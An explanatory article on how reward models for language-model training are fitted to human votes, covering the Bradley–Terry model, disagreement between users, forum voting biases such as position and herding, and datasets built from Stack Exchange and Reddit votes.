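# Learning reward models from votes when people's preferences differ

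## Reward models, votes and differing preferences

A reward model gives each response to a prompt a score meant to reflect how good people find it. During training, companies adjust a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, until it tends to produce responses with higher scores. The scores are based on people's votes. Some voters are paid labellers, and others are ordinary users who press a thumbs-up button or pick one of two answers. Developers usually pool all the votes and fit one reward model to them.

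Pooling votes does little harm where the voters agree. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's judgements of chatbot answers. Someone asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", and another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source. The person preferred the second answer, as almost anyone who knew the facts would. But when the vote is about how long or blunt an answer should be, two careful people can vote in opposite ways without either making a mistake. Researchers call preferences heterogeneous when they would still differ even if nobody made labelling mistakes.

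### From votes to a trained model

The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Its standard form comes from InstructGPT, a model OpenAI built in 2022. Lambert (2025) sets out the steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook still being updated.

Developers begin with a language model that can only continue text and train it on example questions with good answers, about 10,000 of them in the early recipe. They then sample two or more responses to each prompt in a new set and ask people which response is better. Comparing two answers is much easier than writing an ideal one, which is a large part of why developers collect votes. Next they fit the reward model to the votes. It is usually a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. Finally, the language model writes responses to further prompts, the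 reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring kinds of response more likely. InstructGPT used 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for this final step. Researchers call the language model at this stage the policy and treat it as a probability distribution over the possible responses to a prompt.

A reward model is an imperfect stand-in for people's judgement, and a policy that training pushes too hard can end up with responses that score well and read badly. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting point. They maximise

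average reward − τ × KL(policy, starting policy)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and τ sets the price of drifting. (Many papers write this weight as β, a letter that work on disagreement between users needs for something else.) The policy that maximises this expression has a simple form:

π(y | x) is proportional to π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / τ)

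Here x is the prompt, y a response, r the reward, π₀ the starting policy and π the new one. The new policy multiplies each response's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. When τ is small, a slight difference in reward therefore makes a large difference in how often a response appears. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that errors that look minor in the reward model can grow at this step.

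RLHF is now one of several training stages. For mathematics and code, a program can often check the answer and supply the reward, so no votes are needed. AI judges now also do some of the voting, though Lambert reports that the leading laboratories still guard their human preference data as a competitive asset. He says preference training mostly shapes style and other qualities that are hard to quantify. People's preferences also seem most likely to differ on those qualities.

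### The Bradley–Terry model

To get from choices to numbers, developers need an assumption about how the two relate. Nearly all of them use the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It makes the chance of preferring response A to response B depend only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. With equal rewards the chance is 50%. A gap of 1 gives 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 4 gives 98%. Adding the same amount to every reward changes none of these figures, so votes can determine only the differences between rewards.

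Fitting means choosing the rewards that make the recorded votes as probable as possible. For each comparison the training loss is

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

and developers minimise its average over the dataset. If A's reward is higher than B's by 1, a vote for A costs 0.31 and a vote for B costs 1.31. Suppose that 100 people compare the two and 73 choose A. The average loss is then lowest at a gap of log(73/27), which is almost exactly 1. The fitted gap reproduces the vote share.

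That 73% could come from people who all lean towards A but are a little inconsistent, each choosing it about three times in four, or from 73 people who always choose A and 27 who always choose B. Both cases give the same loss and the same fitted reward. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, point out that the designers of RLHF originally had in mind a single, perhaps representative, user with noisy choices. Developers now apply the same formula to large groups of people.

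Some training methods don't use a separate reward model. The best known is direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced by Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) in *Direct Preference Optimization*. DPO rearranges the formula for the best policy to express the reward as τ × log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels because the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt. This gives the loss above with the policy's own probabilities in place of the reward, so developers can train the policy directly on the votes. DPO still fits a Bradley–Terry model to pooled votes, with an implicit reward. Gölz and colleagues treat DPO and RLHF as equivalent in their analysis, and the problems that come from pooling apply to both.

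### Three kinds of vote

The simplest vote is an up or a down on a single response. Chatbots collect these votes with thumbs under each answer. Forums collect them on posts and comments and display the net score, upvotes minus downvotes. A thumbs-up doesn't show whether the same person would have preferred another answer. Developers who want to use the Bradley–Terry loss must therefore build pairs first, for instance by matching a high-scoring response with a lower-scoring one to the same prompt. Forum scores also depend on things other than quality, such as how many people saw the post.

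A choice between two responses fits the formula without any such step. ChatGPT users sometimes get two answers side by side and pick one. Visitors to Arena, a public website that ranks models by such choices, can also declare a tie. Paid labellers often give more detail. In early work on Claude by the AI company Anthropic, they marked their preference on an eight-point scale, from strongly favouring one response to strongly favouring the other. Lambert notes that the developers reduced each mark to a win or loss before training, so the reward model was not trained on the strength of the preference.

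In a panel vote, several people judge the same pair of responses. This is the only one of the three formats that records a head-to-head split on a pair, such as ten to nil or six to four. A panel that splits six to four may have found the responses about equally good, or it may contain two camps with firm and opposite views, and the count doesn't show which. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent projects take the majority's choice as the label and discard the rest as noise, so that a six-to-four pair is recorded the same way as a ten-to-nil pair.

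Whatever the format, the reward model normally receives the prompt and the response but no information about the voter. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgement but is missing from the reward model's input. The most obvious example is the voter's identity, but hidden context also includes the instructions the voter was following and momentary lapses of judgement.

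### Utility, average utility and win rate

Judging whether a reward model serves its users requires a way to describe what each user wants. The standard measure is utility, a number for how much a particular user values a response. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, trace the idea back to Jeremy Bentham and note that a minority of economists think preferences, if they exist, are prohibitively difficult to measure. Researchers can't observe utility directly, so they infer it from choices, which can mislead. *Aggregation*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook, gives the example of someone who eats Doritos whenever they are within reach but would really prefer to eat something healthier.

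Gölz and colleagues put utilities on a scale from 0 to 1 and give each user a separate Bradley–Terry model. A user with utilities u(A) and u(B) for responses A and B chooses A with probability σ(β × (u(A) − u(B))), where β is the choice sharpness, which some papers call temperature. When β is near zero, users choose almost at random. When β is large, they almost always pick the response they value more, even if they value it only slightly more.

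The average utility of a response is the mean of all users' utilities for it. The win rate of response A over response B is the share of people who prefer A to B, or the share of comparisons that A wins. Votes show only the win rate, and the response with the higher win rate can have the lower average utility.

Suppose that 60% of users mildly prefer a short answer (utility 0.6, against 0.5 for a long one), while 40% strongly prefer the long one (utility 1, against 0 for the short one). The long answer has the higher average utility, 0.70 against 0.36. If β is 20, the short answer still wins 53% of comparisons, because users follow even a mild preference most of the time. If β is 4 and the users and their utilities stay the same, those with the mild preference choose almost at random, and the long answer wins 63%.

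### Two groups and one score

A slightly larger example shows why one reward function cannot describe both groups. Suppose 70% of users prefer short answers, with utility 1 for a short answer, 0.5 for a medium one and 0 for a long one. The other 30% have the reverse utilities, and β is 4 for everyone. The last column below gives the win rates implied by the single Bradley–Terry reward that best fits unlimited pooled votes, with each pair compared equally often.

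| Comparison | Users who like short answers | Users who like long answers | All users | Best single reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short beats medium | 88% | 12% | 65% | 62% |
| Medium beats long | 88% | 12% | 65% | 62% |
| Short beats long | 98% | 2% | 69% | 73% |

The single reward does not match even the pooled win rates. If it matched the 65% in the first two rows, the two reward gaps would add up and imply a win rate of 78% in the third row, where the true rate is 69%. More votes would not help, because the table already assumes unlimited votes. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove more generally, in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, that some mixtures of Bradley–Terry users do not fit any single Bradley–Terry model.

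The errors in the last two columns are only three or four percentage points, so a developer who tested the reward model against pooled votes might be quite satisfied with it. But the model is far less accurate for individual users. It predicts a 73% chance that a short answer beats a long one, while for three users in ten the true chance is 2%.

Optimising the policy then widens the gap. In this fit, the short answer's reward is about 0.49 above the medium one's and 0.97 above the long one's. If the policy starts out producing all three lengths equally often and τ is 0.1, then by the formula for the best policy, more than 99% of its answers will be short and roughly one in 17,000 will be long, even though the population split 70 to 30.

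Gölz and colleagues describe the reward from such a fit as the utility of a "mythical" user, an imaginary person whose tastes would best explain everybody's votes. In the example, that person has a mild preference for short answers, which nobody in the population has. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that this imaginary user's ranking of the responses follows an old voting rule, the Borda count, which developers don't have to choose or know about. Developers nonetheless train models on the score as though it measured what people want. The central question is therefore whether a single score fitted to everyone's votes represents the average user's utility, the will of a majority, some compromise between groups, or the tastes of a person who does not exist.

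## What a vote count says about individual users

Votes on a single response are the easiest to trace back to the people who cast them. Suppose n people read an answer on a forum. Each has some chance of upvoting it, some chance of downvoting it, and otherwise does nothing. A reader with a 30% chance of upvoting and a 10% chance of downvoting adds 0.2 to the net score on average. Summing over all the readers gives

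expected net score = n × (average chance of an upvote − average chance of a downvote)

The difference in brackets is the answer's net approval among its readers. Both averages cover only the people who saw the answer, who may not resemble the site's other users.

Net approval combines how many people saw the answer, how willing they were to vote and how many of them approved. If a reader votes with probability v, and a fraction s of that reader's votes would be upvotes, the reader adds v × (2s − 1) to the expected score. An expected score of 40 could come from 40 readers who all upvote, from 100 readers who all vote and split 70 to 30, or from 4,000 readers of whom 1% upvote and the rest don't vote.

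Differences in willingness to vote can even change the sign of the net score. Suppose 900 readers like an answer but upvote it only 1% of the time, while 100 readers dislike it and downvote it 20% of the time. The expected score is 9 − 20 = −11, although 90% of readers like the answer.

The formula has no separate term for how strongly a user feels. Strength of feeling matters only if it makes someone more likely to vote, or more likely to vote in one direction. An upvote from a delighted reader and one from a mildly pleased reader both add 1.

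### Two answers and a hundred readers

Suppose a hundred people read two answers, A and B. Sixty like both but prefer A, and they upvote both. The other forty upvote B and downvote A.

| Answer | Sixty readers | Forty readers | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | upvote | downvote | 20 |
| B | upvote | upvote | 100 |

B's score is 80 points higher, but A would win a pairwise comparison by 60 to 40. A developer who built a training pair from these scores would label B the better answer, and the reward model would learn the opposite of what most of the readers prefer.

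That label may be right, because the majority's favourite may not have the higher average utility. Suppose readers upvote anything they value above 0.5 and downvote anything they value below it. The sixty might value A at 0.9 and B at 0.8, while the forty value A at 0.1 and B at 0.9. B then has the higher average utility, 0.84 against 0.58, and the scores rank the answers correctly. Or the sixty might value A at 1 and B at 0.6, while the forty value A at 0.4 and B at 0.6. A then has the higher average utility, 0.76 against 0.60. Each reader casts the same votes in both cases, so nobody could tell from the votes which case is real.

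Even when people agree about what they like, an answer can outscore a better-liked one because more people saw it. If 1,000 readers vote on one answer, 550 up and 450 down, its score is 100 and its net approval is 10%. If 100 readers see a second answer and vote 75 up and 25 down, its score is 50 and its net approval is 50%. The first answer is less popular but gets twice the score, because it had ten times as many readers.

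Dividing by the number of readers would fix this, but forums rarely publish that number for each answer. Some publish the share of votes that are upvotes. Reddit began showing this share next to the score in June 2014, which lets anyone recover the two vote counts (Stoddard, 2015, *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators*). For example, a score of 100 with 55% upvotes implies 100 / (2 × 0.55 − 1) = 1,000 votes. These counts still leave out readers who didn't vote, and Stoddard points out that an article with five votes might have had five viewers or five hundred.

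### When totals do measure average utility

Expected vote counts can give the exact average utility of each option. *Voting Almost Maximizes Social Welfare Despite Limited Communication* (Caragiannis and Procaccia, 2010) considers a case where each voter's utilities add up to 1 across the options. Each voter casts one vote, choosing an option with probability equal to its utility, so a voter with utilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 votes for the first option half the time. The expected number of votes for an option is then the sum of all voters' utilities for it, and dividing by the number of voters gives its average utility.

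Suppose 60% of a large population have those utilities for options A, B and C, and the other 40% have utilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The expected vote shares are 34% for A, 36% for B and 30% for C. B wins and has the highest average utility, even though it is nobody's favourite. If everyone voted for their favourite, A would get 60%, C 40% and B nothing.

Caragiannis and Procaccia proved that the random element is essential. Under any fixed rule for turning utilities into a single vote, the winner's total utility can be lower than the best option's by a factor that grows with the square of the number of options. If a fixed rule lets voters approve several options, which is closer to how upvotes work, the factor can still grow in proportion to the number of options. With random votes, the loss almost disappears once there are many more voters than options.

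Caragiannis and Procaccia designed a procedure for cooperating machines, such as a team of rovers on Mars with little capacity to communicate. An engineer can program a rover to vote in proportion to its utilities, but forum readers aren't programmed to vote this way. They can vote on several answers or on none, and they usually see only some of the options. Making everyone's utilities add up to 1 also removes differences in how much people like the answers overall. Someone who loves all five answers to a question and someone who barely tolerates them can end up with the same utilities.

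Gölz and colleagues point out that the argument also works if the probability of some observed event is a constant plus a fixed multiple of utility, rather than exactly equal to utility. On a forum, that would mean every reader's chance of upvoting minus chance of downvoting equals c + k × utility, with the same c and k for everyone. The expected score from n readers would then be n × (c + k × average utility), so ranking answers by expected score would rank them by average utility if their audiences were equally large and representative. Readers who upvote whatever they value above 0.5 don't meet this condition, because their behaviour changes abruptly at 0.5 and nowhere else.

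It also fails for choices between two answers if people choose according to a logistic function, as in the Bradley–Terry model. The logistic curve is nearly straight in the middle and flattens towards the ends. With a choice sharpness (β) of 5, a user whose utilities differ by 0.2 picks the preferred answer 73% of the time, and a user whose utilities differ by 1 picks it 99% of the time. The second user cares five times as much but moves the win rate only about twice as far from 50%. A lower β weakens this effect, as in the earlier example of short and long answers, but measuring win rates accurately then takes far more votes.

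### Who sees a response and who votes

Position on the page has a large effect on exposure. For about two weeks in 2014, Stoddard recorded the rankings every ten minutes on Hacker News, a technology forum that shows 30 articles per page. He selected articles that had entered the main ranking with exactly three upvotes within half an hour of submission. Whether they started on the first page or a later one depended on how competing articles happened to be doing at the time. Articles that started on the first page ended with a median score of 35, compared with 5 for the second page and 4 for the third.

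Comments posted early also tend to get more upvotes. *Content Quality vs. Attention Allocation* (2024), a study of mental health discussions on Reddit, compared real upvotes with a simulation in which voters arrived at an even rate and chose at random from the comments already posted. Early comments did well in the simulation because they were available for longer, but they did even better in reality. Higher placement on the page may explain part of the difference. Some of the early comments may also have been posted by bots.

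A more recent study, *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media* (Chan, Choi and colleagues, 2026), analysed 10,000 posts from Reddit's r/popular feed, which shows everyone the same ranked list. It used snapshots taken every two minutes between March 2022 and February 2023. Posts nearer the top attracted comments faster, and activity fell sharply below rank 80. Among posts matched for similar histories, those that moved up the feed went on to receive more comments than those that did not. The study measured the effect of rank on comments, so its figures don't translate directly into votes.

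Public pages don't show who looked at a post without voting. *Consumers and Curators* (Glenski, Pennycuff and Weninger, 2017) used data from 309 Reddit users who installed a browser extension that logged their clicks, page loads and votes for a year from August 2015. About half of them voted in fewer than 1% of their recorded interactions. Participants voted on 41,540 posts, and for 73% of these they had opened neither the content nor the comments before voting. Many of the votes were therefore judgements of a headline, and a reward model trained to predict them from the full text would be learning from people who hadn't read it.

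Participants were also about four times as likely to interact with the top post as with the tenth. *Predicting User-Interactions on Reddit* (Glenski and Weninger, 2017) reports a weaker link between rank and interaction in the same logs, using only the 186 users with at least ten interactions with posts. In that analysis, rank made little difference on the front page and more within individual communities. Neither analysis can separate the effect of a high position from the appeal of the posts that reach it, so the Hacker News comparison is better evidence.

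The 186 users opened posts' content 265,239 times and cast 27,618 upvotes and 2,431 downvotes on posts. Because upvotes outnumbered downvotes by more than eleven to one, a high score may reflect a large audience more than unusual approval. All the users were volunteers, and the researchers warn that the group doesn't represent Reddit's users as a whole, let alone the general public.

### Herding

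So far we have assumed that each reader's vote depends only on that reader. But voters usually see the current score and may follow it, which is called herding. A high score alone doesn't prove herding, because good posts would attract upvotes anyway. Researchers therefore test for it by adding votes at random and observing the votes that follow.

Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, did this with comments on an unnamed news site. Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, did it on Reddit between September 2013 and January 2014. They gave new posts and comments an upvote, a downvote or nothing, and checked the scores four days later. In a 2022 experiment, Wachs, Röseler and colleagues (2026), in *Good Question!*, gave new questions on the programming forum Stack Overflow zero, one or two anonymous upvotes.

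| Experiment | Items | After a random upvote | After a random downvote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muchnik and colleagues, comments | 101,281 | Final score 25% higher | No lasting change on average |
| Glenski and Weninger, Reddit posts | 93,019 | Final score 11% higher | Final score 5% lower |
| Glenski and Weninger, Reddit comments | 96,486 | No clear change in the average | Final score 37% lower |
| Wachs and colleagues, questions | 22,856 | No detectable change in other people's votes | Not tested |

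How each site uses votes helps explain the differences. The site that Muchnik and colleagues studied listed newer comments first regardless of score, so an extra upvote didn't make a comment more prominent, and the effect must have come from people seeing the score. The next viewer was 32% more likely to upvote a comment given a random upvote. Random downvotes attracted further downvotes, but also upvotes from people who apparently wanted to correct them, and the two reactions cancelled out. According to MIT News, herding appeared in stories about politics, business, and culture and society, but not in those about economics, IT or general news.

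Herding could happen because different people decide to vote, or because the same people change their judgement. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, a blog post about the experiment, explains that the researchers could check this because they observed the same users repeatedly. Random upvotes and downvotes both led more people to vote. The researchers found little sign that positive-minded people were especially drawn to upvoted comments, and concluded that changes of opinion were a significant part of the effect. In the formula, an early vote can therefore change both people's willingness to vote and the share who approve.

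On Reddit a vote also moves a post up or down the page, and Glenski and Weninger attribute most of the effect on posts to this change in visibility. They suggest that a single early downvote can push a comment out of the 200 that Reddit displayed by default, which might explain the 37% fall. The comment results are less reliable than the post results. Random assignment should have produced three groups of about the same size, but the groups contained 35,704, 31,830 and 28,952 comments, which do not add up to the total of 128,316 given in the paper's introduction. More comments may have dropped out of some groups than others. Scores on Reddit are also so skewed that a few very successful items strongly affect any average.

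The Stack Overflow result is weak evidence against herding because the questions received so few votes. After four weeks, control questions had about 75 views on average. Random upvotes added about 12 views and raised the chance of receiving a new answer from 56% to 65%. The control questions had gained only 0.07 net votes from about 65 new views, or roughly one vote per thousand views. At that rate, 12 more views would add about 0.01 votes, which is too few for the experiment to detect reliably. Even a 25% increase in votes, as in the 2013 experiment, would add less than 0.02. The paper's vote figures also call for some caution, because one table shows the upvoted questions finishing only 0.22 points ahead even though the researchers had given each of them one or two votes.

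### Which biases public data can correct

Position is the easiest bias to correct, because an article moves up and down the page while its content stays the same. Stoddard compared how fast each article collected votes in different positions, using a model of the form

expected votes in ten minutes = article quality × position effect × age effect × displayed-score effect

He fitted it with Poisson regression, a standard method for counts. For Reddit, he then subtracted each article's share of downvotes from its share of upvotes and multiplied the difference by the article's quality. This product estimates how articles' scores would compare if they had equal audiences and nobody could see the current score. It is close to the net approval in the formula at the start of this section, except that only ratios between articles are meaningful.

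Reddit has no true measure of quality to test this against, so Stoddard turned to MusicLab, an earlier experiment in which visitors could download songs by unknown artists. In eight versions of the site, visitors saw songs in order of popularity, along with the download counts. In a ninth version, the order was random and the counts were hidden. Stoddard fitted the model to the first eight and accurately predicted the downloads in the ninth, apart from a constant factor.

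When he applied the model to forums, articles' raw scores matched their estimated quality better than he had expected. The rank correlation between the two, which would be 1 if they put articles in the same order, was 0.80 on Hacker News and between 0.54 and 0.75 in five Reddit communities. These figures cover only articles that received a reasonable amount of attention. Of about 5,000 articles submitted to Hacker News during the study, only 1,500 reached the main ranking. The rest received too few votes to estimate their quality.

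The effect of the displayed score is harder to isolate, because the score also helps determine the position. When Stoddard included the score in his model, the results for two Reddit communities implied that positions 200 to 300 received more views than the top 50, so he had to leave it out. *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms* (Dev, Karahalios and Sundaram, 2019) addressed the problem with instrumental variables, which change one influence on votes without affecting votes in any other way. Compared with the paper's estimates, ordinary regression overstated the influence of early votes by a factor of about two. It understated the effect of position by a factor of up to 1.9, and the effect of an author's gold badges, a mark of reputation, by a factor of 1.6 to 2.2.

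*Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms* (Liu, Wang and Lee, 2025) uses the order in which votes arrived to estimate how people would have voted if every answer had been at the top of the page with an even split of earlier votes. An upvote counts for more if the answer was far down the page, and a vote against the majority of earlier votes counts for more than one that agrees with it. In a small demonstration, an answer that received three upvotes and then three downvotes had a lower estimated quality than one whose upvotes and downvotes alternated, though both had a net score of zero.

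They applied this to 120 communities on Stack Exchange, the network that includes Stack Overflow. They had no true quality scores to compare with, so they asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to rate the answers. In 75% of the communities, the corrected order matched GPT-4o's ratings more closely than both the raw scores and an earlier correction method. The agreement was still weak. On a scale where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relationship, it rose from 0.08 to 0.26 in the politics community, the highest of the eight communities the paper reports in detail. GPT-4o's ratings are also a doubtful standard for questions on which readers want different things.

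The correction depends on recording everything that influences both early and late votes. Relative length is the only feature of the answers themselves that the model includes. If a well-known author attracts upvotes throughout an answer's life, the model's estimate of the answer's quality will include the effect of the author's reputation. Researchers can add reputation to the model where a site publishes it, and they can remove other influences before training. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a dataset that includes votes on jokes, stories and technical answers, and tests for predictors that reflect something outside the text, such as the time of day of a post.

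All these corrections need more data than final scores. Stoddard needed repeated records of each article's position, and Liu, Wang and Lee needed the full sequence of votes. Both papers acknowledge that even these records contain nothing about people who read an answer and didn't vote. A model can estimate how much attention each position receives relative to the others, but not whether the readers who didn't vote were indifferent, were mildly pleased or never vote at all. It also can't estimate the opinions of people who never saw the answer.

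A forum's operator could fill some of these gaps with private logs of who viewed what. In the example of the hundred readers, the operator could see from the logs that the same sixty people upvoted both answers and that the other forty split their votes, which the published totals don't reveal. But the operator couldn't see that the sixty preferred A, because each of them gave both answers the same vote. Someone would have to ask them to choose between the two.

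## Training reward models on forum votes

Developers have trained reward models on forum votes, despite the biases described above, because millions of votes are available for free, while paid comparisons are slow and expensive to collect. The label for a pair of answers usually records only which one scored higher, not how many people voted or how far apart the scores were.

### From scores to training pairs

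Anthropic used forum votes early on to prepare reward models for later training on human comparisons. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, call this step preference model pretraining. They first trained a language model on millions of pairs from public websites, then on a much smaller set of comparisons for the target task, typically thousands or tens of thousands.

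About 70% of the pretraining pairs came from Stack Exchange. Askell and colleagues gave each answer a score of log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest whole number, and added 1 if the person who asked the question had accepted the answer. Answers with a negative vote total got −1. They paired answers whose scores differed. Because of the logarithm, a gap in votes matters only if it is large relative to the totals. Answers with 2 and 5 upvotes score 2 and 3 and can be paired, but answers with 11 and 21 upvotes both score 4 and can't be, unless the asker accepted one of them. For Reddit, the researchers preferred the comment with more upvotes. The remaining pairs came from Wikipedia, where they preferred the version of a page that an editor had restored after suspected vandalism.

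Pretraining made later training more efficient, especially for models with more than about a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The models did better when the researchers pretrained them to judge each answer separately rather than compare two answers directly. They taught the model that the tag "good" fits the better answer more than "bad" does, and that "bad" fits the worse answer more than "good" does. After further training on 500 comparisons, this version was about 5 percentage points more accurate on average than the one pretrained on direct comparisons. After 5,000 comparisons, its lead was about 2 points.

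Askell and colleagues suspected that a detailed ranking learned from a forum can conflict with the later task, forcing the model to unlearn it. They tested the idea with an invented ranking of 676 symbols. Pretraining on a slightly shuffled version of the ranking helped a model learn the original, while pretraining on a heavily shuffled version was worse than no pretraining. Pretraining on good-or-bad labels worked about as well as pretraining on a moderately shuffled ranking. In this recipe, then, the model learned roughly what good answers look like from the forum votes, and the later comparisons did more to determine its final scores.

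Researchers at Stanford released a public alternative, the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), which contains 385,563 pairs of Reddit comments from 18 communities on subjects such as cooking, law and physics. It addresses the advantage of early comments with a rule on timing. A pair enters the dataset only if the comment with the higher score was not posted before the other one. Suppose one comment appeared at noon and has 50 points, and another appeared at three o'clock and has 80. The later comment had less time to collect votes, so extra time can't explain its lead. If the noon comment had the 80 points, extra time could explain it, and the pair would be left out. (One line of the documentation gives the rule the wrong way round, but the rest of the page agrees with this version.)

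The rule corrects for time but not for the number of readers. A later comment may have had more readers if it rose up the page or appeared just before a busy evening. The rule also excludes every pair in which the earlier comment has the higher score, even when that comment was better. In the example of the hundred readers, if B had come second, the pair would still enter the dataset with B as the preferred answer, although sixty of the readers preferred A.

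SHP's documentation also warns, with credit to Stoddard, that herding may make the labels differ from those that independent voters would produce. The dataset is further limited because it includes only comments with a score of at least 2. Comments that readers clearly disliked are absent, so a model trained on SHP mostly learns to tell liked comments from better-liked ones.

The documentation recommends training on pairs where one comment's score is at least twice the other's. In the cooking community, a model trained this way predicted the labels better, even on many test pairs with closer scores. A model trained on all the data predicted 72–73% of labels correctly. Stanford NLP has since released a larger dataset, *SHP-2*, which adds votes from Stack Exchange.

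### Fifteen million pairs

Language models improve fairly predictably as developers add training text. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) at Alibaba and Fudan University tested whether reward models improve in the same way with more forum votes. To choose a source, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model separately on 800,000 pairs from each of three forums. The version trained on Stack Exchange predicted 62.8% of people's choices between chatbot answers on Arena, compared with 60.2% for Quora and 55.1% for Reddit.

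They then collected about 15 million pairs of answers from Stack Exchange. For each question, they randomly drew two answers with different net scores, counting the asker's acceptance as one extra upvote. They trained models with 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 72 billion parameters on these pairs, using the usual Bradley–Terry loss. The results depended on the kind of test.

| Kind of test | What the reward model has to recognise | Effect of more forum pairs |
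|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | A response with a planted error, or one that reads well but is off the topic | Steady improvement at all three sizes |
| Objective | The correct answer in mathematics, coding, general knowledge or following instructions | No improvement at 1.5 billion parameters, mixed results at 7 billion, improvement on all six tests at 72 billion |
| Subjective | The response chosen by Arena users, trained annotators or GPT-4 | No steady improvement at any size, and sometimes a decline |

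People are most likely to want different things on subjective tests, so the lack of progress there matters most for a population that disagrees. If 70% of people prefer one response to another, no reward model can correctly predict more than 70% of individual choices between them. This limit could explain why a test loss levels off, but disagreement alone would not make it rise. A rising loss suggests that the model is becoming too confident, or that Stack Exchange voters want something different from the people and AI systems that labelled the test.

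Wang and colleagues favour the second explanation and suggest that style is part of it. As training continued, their models relied less on length and formatting, while some of the subjective tests gave higher scores to long, heavily formatted answers. After they adjusted for both features, the largest model generally beat the 7-billion-parameter one on subjective tests, though not on GPT-4's judgements. Training on more forum pairs still didn't help, which they describe as an open question.

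Length also affected how the models learned the forum votes themselves. On Stack Exchange, longer answers tend to get higher scores. Early in training, the model picked the preferred answer 82% of the time when it was longer and only 57% of the time when it was shorter. Accuracy then stayed roughly constant when the preferred answer was longer, and rose slowly, in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training pairs, when it was shorter. A reward model trained on a small set of forum votes may therefore largely measure length.

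Wang and colleagues describe this as learning the majority first and the minority later, meaning the majority and minority of pairs, not of people. A model that gets better at the minority pairs has learned when voters as a whole favour a short answer, but not that some voters usually favour short answers.

Forum votes did help on subjective tests when researchers then trained the model on other preference data, as Askell and colleagues had done. When this later training used 7,000 comparisons, starting from the 72-billion-parameter forum-trained model raised accuracy on Arena choices from 64.8% to 66.7%. The gain was only from 68.1% to 68.9% when it used 800,000. The team also used the forum-trained model as a starting point in Alibaba's training process. The resulting policy scored 78.1 instead of 73.5 on the company's creative writing test and 64.5 instead of 56.6 on its coding test, though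 the paper gives no error margins for these gains.

Wang and colleagues originally assumed that forum votes were noisy and tried to clean them by removing pairs on which an existing reward model disagreed with the votes. This raised accuracy on a standard test called RewardBench from 69.0% to 85.4% for Quora, but only from 84.4% to 84.9% for Stack Exchange. They also trained models only on the Stack Exchange pairs that the filter had rejected, and these models got about 80% of RewardBench wrong. They concluded that developers should treat such contradictions as genuine preferences instead of noise. They may be right, but the experiment can't show it, because training only on votes that contradict a reward model will produce a new model that contradicts it too, whether the voters were mistaken or wanted something else.

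### Turning vote counts into probabilities

Cho, Park and Lee (2024) argue in *VPO* (Vote-based Preference Optimization) that a label should reflect the number of votes on each side. One of their examples is a Reddit discussion about cutting the sugar in recipes. A comment explaining how sugar balances rich ingredients has 101 points, one from someone who always halves the sugar has 15, one from someone who cuts it by a quarter to a half has 14, and one from a pastry chef in Brazil who finds local recipes too sweet has 9. Standard training gives the 101-to-9 pair and the 15-to-14 pair the same label, although the second pair is nearly tied and both its comments recommend much the same thing.

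Their alternative starts with an unknown probability θ that a randomly chosen voter prefers response A to response B. Before seeing any votes, they assume that θ follows a Beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a probability:

prior density of θ is proportional to θ^(c−1) × (1 − θ)^(c−1)

The number c sets how strongly the prior favours an even split. With c = 1, every value of θ is equally likely. With a larger c, values near 0.5 are more likely. If v₁ people vote for A and v₂ vote for B, each independently, the votes follow a binomial distribution:

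probability of the votes is proportional to θ^v₁ × (1 − θ)^v₂

Multiplying the two expressions gives the updated distribution, which is another Beta distribution:

updated density of θ is proportional to θ^(v₁+c−1) × (1 − θ)^(v₂+c−1)

Cho and colleagues use its mean as the training target, because the mean has the smallest expected squared error:

target t = (v₁ + c) / (v₁ + v₂ + 2c)

This is the share of votes for A after adding c imaginary votes to each side. The training loss for a pair then becomes

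−t × log σ(r(A) − r(B)) − (1 − t) × log σ(r(B) − r(A))

which is lowest when σ(r(A) − r(B)) equals t. The best reward gap is therefore log((v₁ + c) / (v₂ + c)). With c = 1, the sugar comments give these targets:

| Votes | Usual label | Vote-based target | Best reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 to 9 | 1 | 0.91 | 2.32 |
| 15 to 14 | 1 | 0.52 | 0.06 |
| 14 to 9 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.41 |

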